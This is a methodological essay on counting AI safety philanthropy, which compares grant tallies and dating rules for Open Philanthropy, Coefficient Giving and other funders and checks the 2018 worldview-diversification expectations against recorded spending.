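The alternatives are to use actual payments or to spread each grant evenly over its term. American private foundations list both the year's payments and the grants approved for future payment in their annual tax returns, but the returns appear late and omit money that donors give through other channels. Spreading requires a known term. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36,566,000 in November 2025, but no published term for the grant seems to exist. FAR.AI's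 grant of September 2025 has one: $28,675,000 over three years. The date rule changes its yearly amounts as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Date rule | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 28.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal parts for three calendar years | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Equal monthly parts from September 2025 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

The 2025 figure is nine times as high under the first rule as under the last. When the analyst has to guess a grant's term, the guess affects how much is assigned to each year. With monthly spreading from November, the 2026 share of Redwood's grant would be $30.5 million if the grant lasts one year and $12.2 million if it lasts three. Commitment dating doesn't require guessing the term, which is one reason to prefer it when many terms are missing.

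An analyst looking for a funder's change of mind should count each grant in full in the year it was committed, because that is when the funder made the decision. Spreading grants evenly over the years they cover can obscure the change. Suppose that all of Coefficient Giving's AI grants covered three calendar years, starting with the year of commitment. Its commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026 would give a spread total of about $506 million for 2026. If it approved nothing in 2027, commitments would fall to zero that year, but the spread total would still be about $450 million. Spreading is better for estimating how much money organisations had to work with, for instance after a major funder disappeared.

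When grants are dated by commitment, a few large approvals can dominate a year. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, so that year will show a peak even if the recipients spend the money gradually. Some commitments are conditional. Resolution's $160 million includes $52 million that depends on its hiring and need for computing power. The analyst should enter the $108 million base in 2026 and record the rest separately until Resolution meets the conditions.

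Dates can also be wrong or inconsistent. Good Ventures' list includes a $1 million grant to 1Day Sooner, a health nonprofit, that has "2021" in its title but is dated November 2023. The mismatch could reflect a late entry, a late payment or a mistake in the title. Comparing years in titles with the date column finds such cases quickly.

### Adjusting for inflation

For his forecasts, Grilo assumed inflation of 1.75% a year, the average for 2010 to 2020. At that rate, prices would have risen 7% between 2020 and 2024, but American consumer prices rose about 21%. In 2020 dollars, Coefficient Giving's $168 million of AI commitments in 2024 is $139 million using actual inflation and $157 million using Grilo's rate. The difference is minor compared with a doubling of the budget, but it could hide or create a small trend.

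Adjusting for inflation is unnecessary when the outcome is AI's share of a funder's budget in the same year, because it affects both amounts equally. When the outcome is an amount of money, the analyst should apply the price index after the date rule, so that each year's part of a multi-year grant is adjusted using that year's prices. A consumer price index may not track the cost of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving has encouraged recipients to budget for higher salaries and more computing power, so the cost of a project can rise much faster than consumer prices. If two datasets agree in one year and the gap between them grows by a few per cent each year after that, they probably use different price adjustments.

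### Checking someone else's dataset

- Look for the date of the download. If the data run up to that date, ignore the last six months.
- Compare the number of AI grants with the funder's website, and the total with any figure the funder has announced.
- Search the recipients for other funders, especially EA Funds, Manifund and Lightcone Commons. If their own grants are also in the data, some money probably appears twice.
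- Find out where MATS and the London Initiative for Safe AI ended up. Their absence means that the dataset leaves out much of field-building.
- Check the ten largest grants by hand for their dates, terms and conditions, since errors there do the most damage.
- Make sure that every funder's grants follow the same date rule and use the same year's prices.
- Ask for the total without investments, contracts and contest prizes.

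## Independent tallies of AI safety funding and why they disagree

Several outsiders have already estimated total AI safety funding from published grants and other sources, so an analyst can start from their tallies instead of building a dataset. These tallies can differ widely even for one funder in one year. For Open Philanthropy in 2024, Thomas Barnes counted $28 million of AI safety grants and Stephen McAleese counted $63.6 million. The funder's own figure, published in September 2026, is $168 million.

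### What the tallies count

The oldest tally, a 2017 count that AI Impacts published as a guest post, adds up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from AI. Where an organisation also did other work, the author estimated the AI share from its projects. For companies, the author multiplied a rough number of safety researchers by $300,000. Measured spending on a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could therefore rise about tenfold even if they did no more work. The author assigned grants to the years when the work was done, so 37% of the money that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded in 2015 counts towards 2016, 31% towards 2017 and the rest towards later years. A count like this shows roughly how much work the field was doing, but it is little use for testing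 a hedge, because a recipient's budget doesn't show which funder changed its mind, or when.

Later tallies start from funders' grant records. Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022) combined public grant records from across effective altruism and found $2.6 billion since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. Maule sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into broader causes and left out areas such as criminal justice reform, which made up about 20% of its grants. Open Philanthropy had announced its 2022 grants only up to about June, so he estimated the full year by dividing by 0.49, the proportion of grants dated January to June in earlier years. This raised the 2022 figure for longtermist grants from the $42.5 million on record to about $87 million. The estimate will be wrong for any year in which the funder gives an unusual share of its money in the second half.

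One reader calculated from the same data that the FTX Future Fund gave about ten times as much to AI in 2022 as Open Philanthropy ($20 million against $1.8 million). Maule replied that the downloadable file keeps only one label per grant. An Open Philanthropy grant of more than $13 million from March 2022 had both the AI label and a broader "Longtermism" label, but the file kept only "Longtermism". Counting that grant as AI funding cuts the ratio to less than 1.4.

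*Historical EA funding data: 2025 update* (Jacco Rubens, 2025) rebuilt the EA funding series from the databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and SFF, added summary figures for animal charities, and converted everything to 2025 dollars. GiveWell's records looked complete only to the end of June 2025, so Rubens doubled its total for the first six months to estimate the full year. The first version showed total funding falling steadily since 2022, with AI and other longtermist causes gaining at the expense of global health.

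Readers soon found that the 2025 figures were too low. Open Philanthropy's database might have been missing as much as half of that year's grants on global catastrophic risks, and GiveWell expected to grant $350 million, about $155 million more than Rubens had estimated. Rubens raised both figures, adjusted Open Philanthropy's 2024 total for grants that are added to the database late or never, and included two more organisations that direct donors' money. The corrected data contradict the conclusion that funding was falling, and Rubens no longer stands by it. They don't establish a rise either, because the corrections apply only to the latest years, which Rubens warns are "really not comparable with earlier years".

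Another reader pointed out that many grantmakers outside effective altruism support the same charities, so the trend among funders in the spreadsheet may not match the trend in what the charities receive. The reader proposed counting what the charities received, as in the 2017 tally, but those data are hard to collect.

Barnes and McAleese counted AI safety alone. McAleese published his overview in 2023 and updated it in January 2025, estimating 2024 funding at $111.2 million. His total included Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF, FLI, Manifund, the US National Science Foundation and two grant programmes funded by AI companies. It left out the companies' own safety research, which he had separately estimated at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). The total may also double-count a small amount, because Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the $20 million that the National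 Science Foundation planned to spend over 2023 and 2024.

His figure for SFF is probably too low. He attributed $13.2 million to AI safety out of $19.9 million in SFF grants in 2024, but the fund's own chart shows $41 million for that year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. He may have counted only the main grant round.

Barnes, who posts as 22tom, made a narrower tally in October 2024. He downloaded Open Philanthropy's list of grants, kept those labeled AI, removed policy grants and sorted the rest by research area, mostly from their titles. He found that technical funding had peaked in 2022. He projected that technical funding excluding evaluations and benchmarks would fall from $62.1 million that year to $10.8 million in 2024.

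*EA Grants Database* (Brian Foerster, 2026) introduced a website meant to stay current by drawing on funders' published data through a script that runs in seconds. On launch day in February, a user noticed that the site had no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although the funder's own pages listed newer ones. Foerster fixed the fault within hours, but anyone who had already downloaded the data would have seen about five months without a Coefficient Giving grant. Rubens now directs readers to Foerster's site for newer figures.

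Manifund publishes the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which first appeared in mid-2026, and its staff later built a larger database called Trace. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants, going back to 2003. An AI system assigned most of the cause labels, and staff filled gaps with their best guesses for funders that don't report. For one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, itemised grants make up only 9% of an estimated $47 million. Trace is therefore better for finding who supported a particular organisation than for measuring a trend.

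### Reconciling the figures for 2024

Barnes's total and the official one are $140 million apart. A figure from March 2025 helps break down the difference. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in 2024. Barnes counted a similar category, so the $22 million gap between this figure and Barnes's total should have little to do with scope. If grants had continued at the same pace for the last two months of the year, Barnes's total would have reached about $34 million. The other $16 million must come from faster grantmaking at the end of the year, from grants that Open Philanthropy published late or not at all, or from different judgments about which grants are technical. The public figures don't show how much each contributed.

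The remaining $118 million is the difference between Berger's figure for technical research and the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and field-building combined. Security probably accounts for little of it, since Berger wrote that this work had lacked a clear owner inside the organisation in recent years. Policy grants may account for some. McAleese's count exceeds Berger's by about $14 million, so unless they classified grants very differently, at least that much of McAleese's count went to something other than technical research.

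Field-building spending is harder to estimate because Open Philanthropy put much of it under its catastrophic-risk labels. Good Ventures' list for September 2023 to March 2024 includes $38.1 million in grants under those labels, of which $6.9 million clearly concerned AI. Those amounts are equivalent to $65 million and $12 million a year. The larger figure is a generous estimate because it includes work unrelated to AI.

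| Part of the 2024 figure | Amount ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical grants on record by October (Barnes) | 28 | 28 |
| November and December at the same pace | 6 | 34 |
| Rest of the technical total that Berger reported | 16 | 50 |
| Other grants in McAleese's count | 14 | 64 |
| Grants under the catastrophic-risk labels | 12 to 65 | 75 to 129 |
| Unexplained | 39 to 93 | 168 |

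These steps are rough. The list behind the fifth row overlaps with 2024 by only three months. If McAleese's count missed some technical grants, then more of what it did include was policy work, and the unexplained amount is smaller. If the official figure excludes policy work, the unexplained amount is larger, but the figure's description doesn't mention policy. Coefficient Giving doesn't list the grants behind the $168 million, so an outsider can't settle either point.

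Late publication could explain only part of the gap. Even if McAleese's January 2025 data had lacked half of the year's grants, his complete count would have been $127 million, still $41 million short of $168 million. Money from other donors may explain some of the difference, since Berger wrote that the grants database generally omitted it. If other donors supplied 15% of the AI money, as they did of the total, their share would be $25 million. The true amount for AI was probably smaller, because the organisation's main project with other donors that year was a $104 million fund against lead poisoning. Grants that the funder chose never to publish make up some of the rest.

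Scope also affects McAleese's total for the whole field. He puts 2024 funding from all funders at $111.2 million, which is less than Open Philanthropy alone now reports for that year.

The missing grants affect how the money was divided as well as the total. Barnes classed 68% of technical funding, about $19 million, as evaluations and benchmarks, which left about $9 million for everything else. Berger reported roughly $25 million for benchmarks out of $50 million, or about half. The list Barnes used therefore included about three-quarters of the benchmark money but little more than a third of the rest. On Berger's figures, funding for other technical work fell by about 60% from 2022, not the 83% Barnes had projected. Berger's category is narrower than Barnes's, so some of the other $25 million may also have paid for evaluations. Still, a test of whether a hedge had moved money away from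 evaluations could produce different results with the October data and the full-year data.

### Reconciling the figures for 2025

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a higher total for Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2025 than the funder itself reports. The bulletin's first edition put the total at about $400 million and the edition of 1 November 2026 puts it at $409 million, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million. The bulletin adds up the public lists of two funds, which show $324.3 million for Navigating Transformative AI and $85.0 million for Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities.

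The public lists include some grants that don't belong in the official figure, such as catastrophic-risk work unrelated to AI, and omit some commitments that do. Assuming both sources date grants the same way, the extra grants exceed the omitted commitments by about $58 million, so at least that much of the bulletin's total must fall outside the official scope.

If every grant from the AI fund counts towards the official figure, *x* is at most the $85 million in the other fund, and *u* is at most about $27 million, or 8% of the official total. If the official figure leaves out policy grants, both amounts could be much larger.

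The official 2025 figure of $351 million includes field-building, while the database shows $324.3 million for the AI fund alone. The bulletin's compiler treats the $27 million difference as evidence that the database understates the funder's AI giving, but the difference would disappear if a little under a third of the second fund's money went to AI field-building.

The way grants are dated and labelled adds to the uncertainty. In the second half of September 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving had moved grants to other years or categories. An analyst could therefore have measured a gap of $70 million in mid-September and $58 million two weeks later, without any new decision by the funder. Counts can also rise. The first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed 184 grants for 2025 in the AI fund, and the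 current edition lists 189.

### False jumps and false falls

A change of source can affect a comparison more than the change in funding does. Comparing McAleese's 2024 figure for Open Philanthropy with the official figure for 2025 would show AI funding rising from $63.6 million to $351 million, a factor of 5.5. The official series shows it growing by a factor of 2.1. The remaining factor of 2.6 is the ratio between the two sources' figures for 2024.

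| Comparison for Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Apparent change |
|---|---|
| McAleese for 2023 ($46 million) to McAleese for 2024 ($63.6 million) | Up 38% |
| McAleese for 2023 to the official figure for 2024 ($168 million) | 3.7 times as much |
| McAleese for 2024 to the official figure for 2025 ($351 million) | 5.5 times as much |
| Official figure for 2024 to official figure for 2025 | 2.1 times as much |
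| Public lists for 2025 ($409 million) to public lists for 2026 up to 1 November ($287 million) | Down 30% |

The second row would badly mislead anyone testing whether the 2023 essay contest changed funding. The official series begins in 2024, so an analyst might take the earlier figure, $46 million, from McAleese. AI funding would then appear to have more than tripled just after the contest. Within McAleese's own series it rose by 38%, which is unremarkable for a funder whose yearly totals vary so much.

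The last row contains the opposite mistake. For 2026, the public lists included $287 million in grants by the start of November, less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. The lists were missing the $160 million grant to Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. An analyst who compared the lists for the two years would report a sharp fall in funding during the largest expansion so far.

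Totals for the whole field have the same problem. The bulletin's entries for 2025 add up to about $566 million, five times McAleese's total for 2024, with some overlap between funders. But about $115 million comes from four funders missing from his table, including $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. Longview was already giving in 2024, at somewhat less than half that rate, so part of the apparent growth is money the earlier tally left out. The bulletin's table has no row for the National Science Foundation or FLI. McAleese also counted only about two-thirds of SFF's grants as AI safety, whereas the bulletin's table includes all $35 million for 2025.

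### Which series to use

The best choice depends on the question, and no series is good for all of them.

| Question | Series to use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Did Coefficient Giving's AI total change between 2024 and 2026? | Coefficient Giving's own figures | Three points, no list of grants, and 2026 is a forecast |
| Did Open Philanthropy's AI total change before 2024? | Its published grants, or McAleese's yearly figures | Much field-building and all unpublished grants are missing |
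| Did the mix of technical research change? | Individual grants, classified as Barnes did | Late grants can change the percentages |
| Did money move between causes? | Maule for earlier years, Rubens for a longer series | The corrected figures for 2024 and 2025 don't match earlier years |
| How large was the whole field in 2025? | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | Some entries are guesses, and some money appears twice |
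| How much work was the field doing before 2017? | AI Impacts | Company spending is a rough estimate |
| Who funded a particular organisation? | Manifund's Trace, checked against the funder's records | AI-assigned labels and lump estimates |

The official series is probably more reliable for growth than for the amount of funding in a given year. Coefficient Giving published all three figures together under one description, so if its definition of AI safety work is too broad or too narrow, that should affect each year similarly. However, the figures appeared in a post about how fast the funder was expanding, and a definition that suited 2026 might leave out some of what it counted as AI safety work in 2024, which would make the growth look larger than it was. Outsiders could check this if they had a list of the grants behind each total.

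For anything before 2024, an analyst has to rely on published grants. Some grants are published late, so the comparison is fairest when each year's data are equally old. To test for a change in 2024, an analyst could compare the 2023 grants as listed in January 2024 with the 2024 grants as listed in January 2025. Both lists would be missing roughly the same proportion of grants, unless the funder had changed how quickly it publishes.

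When a question spans both series, it is safer to show them separately, with both values for 2024, and to claim a change only if it appears within one of them. The alternative is to join them by multiplying the older figures by 2.6, so that they match the official one in 2024. McAleese's $46 million for 2023 then becomes about $121 million. This removes the false jump and preserves the 38% growth, but it assumes that the public count captured the same fraction of the money in both years. Nobody can check that assumption with so much of the 2024 difference unexplained.

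When calculating AI's share of a budget, the numerator and denominator should have the same scope. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025. AI made up about a third of that total using the official figure, and about two-fifths using the bulletin's. That difference is larger than many of the changes in allocation an analyst might hope to detect.

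## Open Philanthropy's diversification commitments against its recorded spending

Worldview diversification concerns how a whole budget is divided, so testing it requires a record of all spending, not only the AI grants. In the January 2018 Open Philanthropy post that proposed the buckets, Karnofsky described the intended division and gave numbers for parts of it. Those numbers are the closest any AI safety funder has come to a written prediction about its own hedge.

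### Why a single measure would pick one worldview

Karnofsky imagined a funder dividing $100 million between campaigns against cages for hens and GiveWell's top charities. In his example, a dollar spent on the campaigns improves 1,000 years of chicken life, while the charities need $500 to improve one year of human life by a similar amount. The funder values a year of chicken life at 0.5% of a human year, which allows for the chance that chickens don't matter. A dollar spent on the campaigns then does as much good as improving five years of human life, or 2,500 times as much as a dollar given to the charities. Even if returns diminished so sharply that ten times the money did only twice the good, the best split would give the charities only about $1,400 of the $100 million.

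Counting future generations can give extinction prevention a far larger lead. Karnofsky thought the chance was "easily over 10%" that he would eventually value preventing extinction at a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved today implies. A funder that multiplies 10% by a trillion would weight extinction prevention by an extra factor of a hundred billion, and only a minuscule chance of success could offset that.

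He had several reasons for not following this arithmetic. Some people favour near-term giving because they distrust speculative calculations, and another speculative calculation can't settle whether they are right. A funder that spent all its money on reducing catastrophic risk would also rarely find out whether its grants had worked, so it would learn slowly and have little to show other donors.

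Karnofsky's last reason was the "outlier opportunities" principle. Suppose the funder in his example finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. That is 1,000 times as good as GiveWell's charities but only 40% as good as the hen campaigns, so a funder with a single measure would turn it down. He thought that a funder who found both worldviews plausible should pay for the treatment, because the funder would be giving up an ordinary amount of good by one standard for an extraordinary amount by the other.

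### How the buckets divide the money

A funder with separate buckets pays for the treatment at once from the human-centred bucket, because no other option for that money is nearly as good. The funder doesn't have to decide how many chickens equal a person, but must still decide how large each bucket should be. The simplest answer is to make them equal. Karnofsky called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled" and proposed to adjust it.

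One adjustment is for credence, the probability the funder assigns to a worldview being right. Karnofsky suggested estimating this by asking how likely one would be to endorse the worldview after long reflection. He also gave an example where credence alone looks inadequate. A funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's best grants would do 1,000 times as much good if B is right as A's best grants would if A is right. Dividing the money by credence gives B 20%. Comparing them on a single measure, credence multiplied by good done, gives B 200 and A 0.8, so B gets nearly everything. Karnofsky expected to compromise between these answers but didn't say where, so almost any share above 20% for B would be consistent with his framework.

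Fairness agreements can change the shares again. They are deals between worldviews, like the one over the risk of civilisational collapse, but Karnofsky imagined the worldviews making them before anyone knew which global risks existed. Under such an agreement, the longtermist buckets would get extra money if the risks turned out to be larger or more neglected than expected, which he believed had happened with AI. A similar agreement could account for other donors, so that a worldview with 99% of the world's philanthropy behind it would get less from Open Philanthropy.

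The principle of funding outlier opportunities instead supports minimum funding for each worldview. Karnofsky suggested that the first money spent on a cause, enough to hire staff and fund the very best grants, might often be an outlier opportunity by that worldview's standard. A funder following this principle would keep a modest programme for each worldview, even when the funder's credence or the fairness agreements favoured another.

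He also wanted some buckets for reasons that didn't depend on any worldview. Science and policy programmes would build expertise and attract advisers, which could help every other bucket. The "straightforward charity" bucket was for giving that plainly helps the less fortunate. It came from an intuition he shared with the organisation's board, including Tuna and Moskovitz. He thought the other board members would probably agree that without this bucket they would worry more about deceiving themselves. A human-centred worldview doesn't guarantee such giving, because the best grants under it could be as hard to explain as those for AI safety.

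### Objections to the choice of worldviews

The philosopher Richard Chappell supports worldview diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy has chosen the wrong worldviews. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, he argues that the near-term, human-only bucket has no adequate philosophical basis. The bucket seems to depend on counting only people who exist now and on ignoring animals because they are not human, and he finds neither position plausible. If animals counted, near-term money might have to go to helping vast numbers of shrimp instead of poor people.

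Chappell proposes three buckets: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and high-impact long shots. Malaria charities belong in the second because a child who survives in good health is likely to benefit other people for decades. Pain relief for human fetuses belongs in the first, alongside animal welfare, because it reduces suffering without adding much capacity. The choice among buckets depends mainly on how far to trust explicit estimates for speculative projects and how much good people's lives do through their later effects. Chappell thinks it is more reasonable to be uncertain about these largely factual questions than about whether animals or future people matter.

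One reader replied that a funder seeking to increase capacity would not choose GiveWell's charities. The reader argued that such a funder would favour people better placed to contribute than those in extreme poverty, and would spend more on education and perhaps on raising birth rates. Chappell answered that the cost of saving a life probably varies much more than people's likely contribution, so giving in poor countries would still be the better choice. Another reader objected that many donors value saving a human life for its own sake, which none of the three buckets captures. The second objection is harder to answer if the buckets are meant to cover views that thoughtful donors hold, although Chappell wanted to include only views he thought well justified.

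Adopting Chappell's buckets would move little money between AI and global health at first. Within the health budget, it would shift money from end-of-life care to work with lasting effects. Coefficient Giving's newer funds for economic growth would fit his second bucket, but its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) presents them as the result of a search for more cost-effective grants, so they are weak evidence that anyone changed worldview.

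Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, which Chappell's criticism also helps to explain. If Open Philanthropy had applied a single near-term standard that included animals, most of its near-term money would have gone to hen campaigns. The straightforward charity bucket explains the actual spending better than a belief that animals don't matter, which Karnofsky thought no evidence could justify with high confidence.

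### What Open Philanthropy expected

The 2018 post contains four expectations with numbers:

- Longtermist buckets would together receive at least 50% of available capital.
- Straightforward charity, in practice GiveWell's recommendations, would receive about 10% of available capital.
- Policy-oriented causes would receive at least $50 million a year for at least the next five or so years.
- Scientific research would also receive at least $50 million a year over that period.

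Karnofsky called the approach tentative, expected its results to guide giving for one to five years, and warned that all of them "could easily change dramatically". A shortfall would therefore show that Open Philanthropy had changed its plan rather than broken a promise. He also expected a "substantial allocation" to farm animal welfare, but gave no checkable figure.

The first two expectations are about capital, which is all the money available to give over the funder's lifetime. The same share of capital can produce very different shares of a single year's spending. Suppose a funder with $10 billion reserves a tenth of it for GiveWell's recommendations. Ignoring investment returns, it could spend that $1 billion at $200 million a year for five years, or at $25 million a year for forty. In a year when the funder gives away $400 million in total, GiveWell's share would be 50% under the first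 schedule and about 6% under the second, though both schedules spend a tenth of the capital on GiveWell's recommendations.

Open Philanthropy set one yearly minimum. It split the 10% for straightforward charity into two halves, and the "fixed" half was to provide at least 5% of total giving every year. The other half, 5% of all available capital, could be spent whenever it would do the most good. Open Philanthropy offered GiveWell a range of timelines for spending this flexible half, from five years to more than fifty, and GiveWell chose one near the fast end. The two amounts for 2017, minus support already allocated to GiveWell itself and to its incubation grants, rounded to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities.

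Longtermist spending has no such rule. Outsiders also can't tell which bucket paid for an AI safety grant, since the benefits to people alive today could justify it on their own. Open Philanthropy considered a spreadsheet showing the median share that its staff would give to each worldview. Publishing it every year would at least show outsiders how Open Philanthropy intended to divide its money.

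### The yearly split

The table combines several sources because no single one covers 2015 to 2026. The funder's own figures for AI and biosecurity start in 2024, so the rows before 2024 and the later rows can't be read as one trend. "Everything else" includes global health, animal welfare, science, economic growth, and any catastrophic-risk grants outside AI and biosecurity.

| Year | Longtermist ($ million) | Everything else ($ million) | Longtermist share | Source and scope |
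|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021, yearly average | 31, AI only | No matching figure | Unknown | Grilo, in 2020 dollars |
| 2017 | At least 30 | At least 75 | Unknown | One grant to OpenAI (Forbes India); GiveWell's top charities (Open Philanthropy) |
| 2019 | About 90 | About 170 | About a third | Rough outside estimate |
| 2022 | About 87 | No matching figure | Unknown | Maule, scaled up from half a year |
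| 2023 | 46, AI only | Not separable | 6%, AI only | McAleese; Open Philanthropy's total of over 750 |
| 2024 | 198 | About 470 | About 30% | Coefficient Giving; total inferred from its growth in 2025 |
| 2025 | 416 | About 600 | About 40% | Coefficient Giving; total from the Coefficient Giving annual letter |
| 2026 | Over 1,150 | About 850 or 1,480 | About 57% or 44% | Coefficient Giving and calculations below |

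In the 2019 row, longtermist grants are about a third of Open Philanthropy's total giving, but more than half of the roughly $155 million that didn't go to GiveWell's recommendations. An analyst using a database that leaves out the GiveWell money could therefore report that Open Philanthropy had reached its 50% expectation.

Counting only grants labeled as AI greatly understates longtermist giving in 2023. Adding grants with catastrophic-risk labels raises the share of the 2023 total from 6% to 16%, or about $120 million a year when the grants on Good Ventures' list for September 2023 to March 2024 are annualized.

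The longtermist share of 2025 spending also depends on which grants are counted. Using the two catastrophic-risk funds' public grant lists instead of the official AI figure raises longtermist spending from $416 million to $474 million, or about 47% of the total, though some of those grants may have little to do with the long-run future. With either figure, longtermist causes received less than half of the money in a year when their funding grew very fast.

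### GiveWell's allocation

Coefficient Giving reports that it had committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations before the past year's increases.

| Date | New amount | Years covered | Funding bar in global health and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $300 million | Three years | About 2,100x |
| December 2025 | $175 million | 2026 | About 2,000x |
| July 2026 | $825 million, making $1 billion | 2026 | About 1,000x |
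| November 2026 | $3.5 billion | 2027 and 2028 | No new figure |

The October 2023 commitment was worth $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy had just raised its global health bar. Coefficient Giving later attributed that change to falling assets, better opportunities and "shifting allocations in our portfolio". The last reason suggests that the near-term side's share of the money had shrunk, although Coefficient Giving didn't say by how much.

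By December 2025, Good Ventures' assets were about 50% higher than at the end of 2023. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for GiveWell early with $175 million for 2026, which it expected to be "a little over 10%" of the year's giving. It linked the renewal to the 2018 idea of straightforward charity, so the match with the old working figure of 10% was probably deliberate. But its main stated reason was cost-effectiveness. After revising how it converts GiveWell's estimates into its own units, it expected the extra money to make the last dollar spent by GiveWell about as cost-effective as the last dollar spent by its own global health programmes.

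Berger and his co-author Otis Reid disagreed about whether diversification added anything. Berger saw "a modicum of worldview diversification" in supporting GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants alongside riskier work on policy and research. Reid thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already captured the benefits. They also aimed to give GiveWell slightly more than their calculations implied, because they suspected they were mildly biased towards their own programmes. This correction is also a small hedge, but against poor judgment within one worldview.

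Berger and Reid disagreed again in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised the 2026 amount to $1 billion. Berger now called the extra diversification "modestly valuable", while Reid still gave it no separate weight. Since the people who made the case for the increase disagreed about whether the hedge mattered, it is hard to attribute much of the additional $825 million to the hedge. A funder claiming success for its hedge would have had good reason to present the money as diversification.

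In July, Coefficient Giving described the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", and its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) repeated that description in September. On 30 November, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. The total for 2026 to 2028 is now $4.5 billion, an average of $1.5 billion a year, so a larger increase has followed the one described as one-off. Reid attributed the acceleration primarily to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster and did not give diversification as a reason.

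Grants are far behind these commitments. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 grants on GiveWell's recommendation in 2026, worth about $373.4 million, or 37% of the $1 billion commitment. In July, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* noted that the commitment roughly matched everything GiveWell hoped to grant in 2026.

Addeh (2026), in *Gavi Secures $214m to Reverse Malaria Vaccine Funding Cuts*, reports that GiveWell will give the vaccine alliance Gavi up to $214 million of Coefficient Giving's money if Gavi's board approves it in December. That is more than half of the year's recorded grants, so the grant's date and the board's decision could noticeably change GiveWell's share of 2026 spending.

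Until now, Coefficient Giving has paid charities directly on GiveWell's advice and listed each grant itself. It will instead give the new $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will choose the recipients and make the grants. An analyst who counts both the transfer and GiveWell's grants from it would overstate near-term spending by up to $2 billion.

### Two billion dollars does not cover 2026

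Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. TNW took roughly half of this to be the GiveWell allocation. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, but Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI alone. Biosecurity had already received over $150 million by September. These three amounts total more than $2.15 billion, excluding animals, science and the rest of global health.

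Other statements also imply a higher total. If $175 million was a little over 10% of planned giving, December's plan was for somewhat less than $1.75 billion. BusinessDay's *The money is changing* reports that Berger expected giving to grow by half in 2026, which implies about $1.5 billion. Adding July's $825 million to these plans gives between $2.3 billion and $2.6 billion. The true figure may be closer to $3 billion, because in March Berger still warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

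Berger's remarks to Smith don't resolve the problem. He said in late August that Coefficient Giving had so far spent more than twice as much as last year. If he was comparing that spending with all of 2025, it had already passed $2 billion. If he was comparing it with the same months of 2025, the year's total could still be $2 billion.

The likeliest explanation is that the $2 billion counts GiveWell's money only when it reaches a charity. Setting aside AI, biosecurity and $100 million for GiveWell's recommendations, the rest of the 2025 portfolio came to about $480 million. If that amount stayed the same in 2026, the totals would be:

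| How GiveWell's money enters the total | AI and biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations | Other programmes | Total | Longtermist share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | $1,150 million | $1,000 million | $480 million | $2,630 million | 44% |
| Grants made by 30 November | $1,150 million | $373 million | $480 million | $2,003 million | 57% |

The second total is very close to $2 billion, but partly by luck. Nobody in September knew exactly how much GiveWell would have granted by the end of November, and Coefficient Giving says its other programmes are growing too. The second row also mixes two date rules, counting AI money at approval and GiveWell's money at a later stage. The first row is the better guide to the year's decisions, and on that basis AI commitments would have to reach about $1.33 billion before longtermist causes received half.

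### Checking the 2018 expectations

Checking the capital shares requires an estimate of capital. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025 and the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion, after more than $4 billion in donations. Including those donations, the total is about $25 billion, excluding some money in donor-advised funds.

| Expectation | Evidence | Verdict |
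|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of capital to longtermist buckets | About $1.8 billion for AI and biosecurity in 2024–2026, or 7% of $25 billion | Untestable so far |
| About 10% of capital to straightforward charity | Over $5.5 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations, about a fifth of $25 billion | Met, if Coefficient Giving pays what it has promised |
| At least 5% of each year's giving to straightforward charity | Roughly 10% to 15% a year in 2023–2025, and more in 2026 | Met in those years if the $300 million is spread evenly |
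| At least $50 million a year for policy | About $32 million for near-term US policy in 2019, from all effective altruist donors | Untestable |
| At least $50 million a year for science | About $22 million under the science label in 2019, from the same donors | Untestable |

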